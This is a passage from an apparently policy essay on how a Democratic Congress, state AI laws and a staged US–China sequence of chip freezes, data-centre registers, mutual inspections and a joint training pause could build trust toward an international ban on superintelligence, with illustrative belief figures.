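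The Democratic Congress that arrives in January 2027 can investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). It could hold public hearings on the attack on Hugging Face and make companies hand over their records. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by the Center for American Progress, thinks that honestly showing China what Americans are observing would be "a huge way to influence" it. Congress could do that even while Trump called the danger a hoax.

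A law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models could also partly meet CCTV's condition that American rules must first bind American companies. Hashim expects such a law early in 2027. Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write an earlier bill, argues that Democrats should not wait until 2028 (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). The law would replace Trump's secret licensing system with published rules, and the agency that ran it might later enforce a ban. It would be a credible signal to the extent that it delayed American models.

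But Congress cannot make Trump negotiate, and he can veto its bills, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. An override would need two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in a full House. Hashim's highest estimate for the Democrats was 261.

Beijing may also find Congress's signals contradictory. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Yet bills to tighten chip controls had broad support in both parties by June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), whose own bill was one of them. Congress could restrain American laboratories within a few weeks of passing tighter chip controls that confirm China's fear of containment.

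More scrutiny could also make companies reluctant to promise anything. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. Companies might then offer fewer pauses, but Beijing could trust those pauses more.

Some states already have AI laws. California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will impose similar duties from January 2027. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. Chinese officials can read the published documents, and Trump cannot repeal these laws by executive order. The laws show that American companies can operate under public rules and that demand for them does not depend on one president.

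None of the three laws limits how large a model a company may train, so they burden companies far less than a pause would. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, and a state that tied its AI rules to Chinese conduct would risk losing in court. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because it conflicted with federal sanctions policy.

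Congress could also override the state laws. A June 2026 draft bill would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Democrats win Congress* that the election upset Republican plans for such a law. But a federal compromise could still replace some state rules.

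### A sequence of matched steps

The steps could work better together than alone. The example below starts from the SI Dialogue and uses invented figures to show how the evidence could accumulate. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that America is sincere, and that a sincere government would be 1.4, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times as likely as an insincere one to take the American steps in the first four stages, respectively.

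| Stage | American step | Chinese step | China's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze, three months | Announces the sequence, issues no new chip rules, postpones the February deadline | Suspends countermeasures and agrees to published rules for the incident channel | 26% |
| 2. Registers, three months | Lists its largest data centres and offers the chip amnesty | Lists its own, including smuggled chips | 34% |
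| 3. Trial inspections, six months | Admits Chinese inspectors to one data centre | Admits American inspectors to one | 51% |
| 4. Joint pause, three months | Stops its largest training runs under inspection | Does the same | 72% |
| 5. Ban | Conditional law takes effect; chip rules now apply only to countries outside the ban | Adopts the same limits in law | |

During the freeze, the United States risks a few more months of Chinese access to rented chips. China gives up very little, because it has only threatened countermeasures against the November rule. The freeze would most likely fail because of other actions in Washington, such as officials adding Chinese companies to the Entity List or Congress passing a chip bill.

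The registers would be more dangerous for China. Satellites can already find most large American data centres, but a Chinese list that included smuggled chips would show American officials how the smugglers operated. If Beijing left those chips out and American intelligence found them, Congress would call it cheating. Both governments could start with sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, which are the easiest to check from space.

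During the trial inspections, each host country could secretly start training runs to test whether the visiting inspectors find them. Both countries would risk espionage, and China's Ministry of State Security would probably object more strongly than any American agency. If inspectors missed most of the hidden runs, neither country should proceed to a pause, however much goodwill the visits had created.

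At 51 per cent, China's confidence would still be below the two-thirds it needs to stop without inspectors. Good inspections could lower that threshold to about one-half, as in the earlier example, making a short pause only just worth the risk. If China cheated undetected for three months, the American lead would shrink from about six months to three. If the United States cheated, China would fall further behind and have fewer chips to catch up with. The two sides would also disagree over where to set the limit, because a limit that stopped only the largest American training runs would not restrict China.

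If an insincere American government were twice as likely as a sincere one to issue a new chip rule just before the pause, such a rule would lower China's confidence in American sincerity back to 34 per cent and cancel the effect of the inspections.

In the last stage, both countries would give up superintelligence itself, and under MIRI's exit terms they could not leave with their large chip clusters intact. Congress would need to have passed the conditional law by then, with Trump's signature. The first four stages take 15 months, so a sequence beginning in February 2027 would reach the last stage in May 2028, six months before Americans elect a new president. Chinese leaders might prefer to wait for the result. If Amodei is right about how soon swarms of AI agents could become dangerous, even 15 months may be too long.
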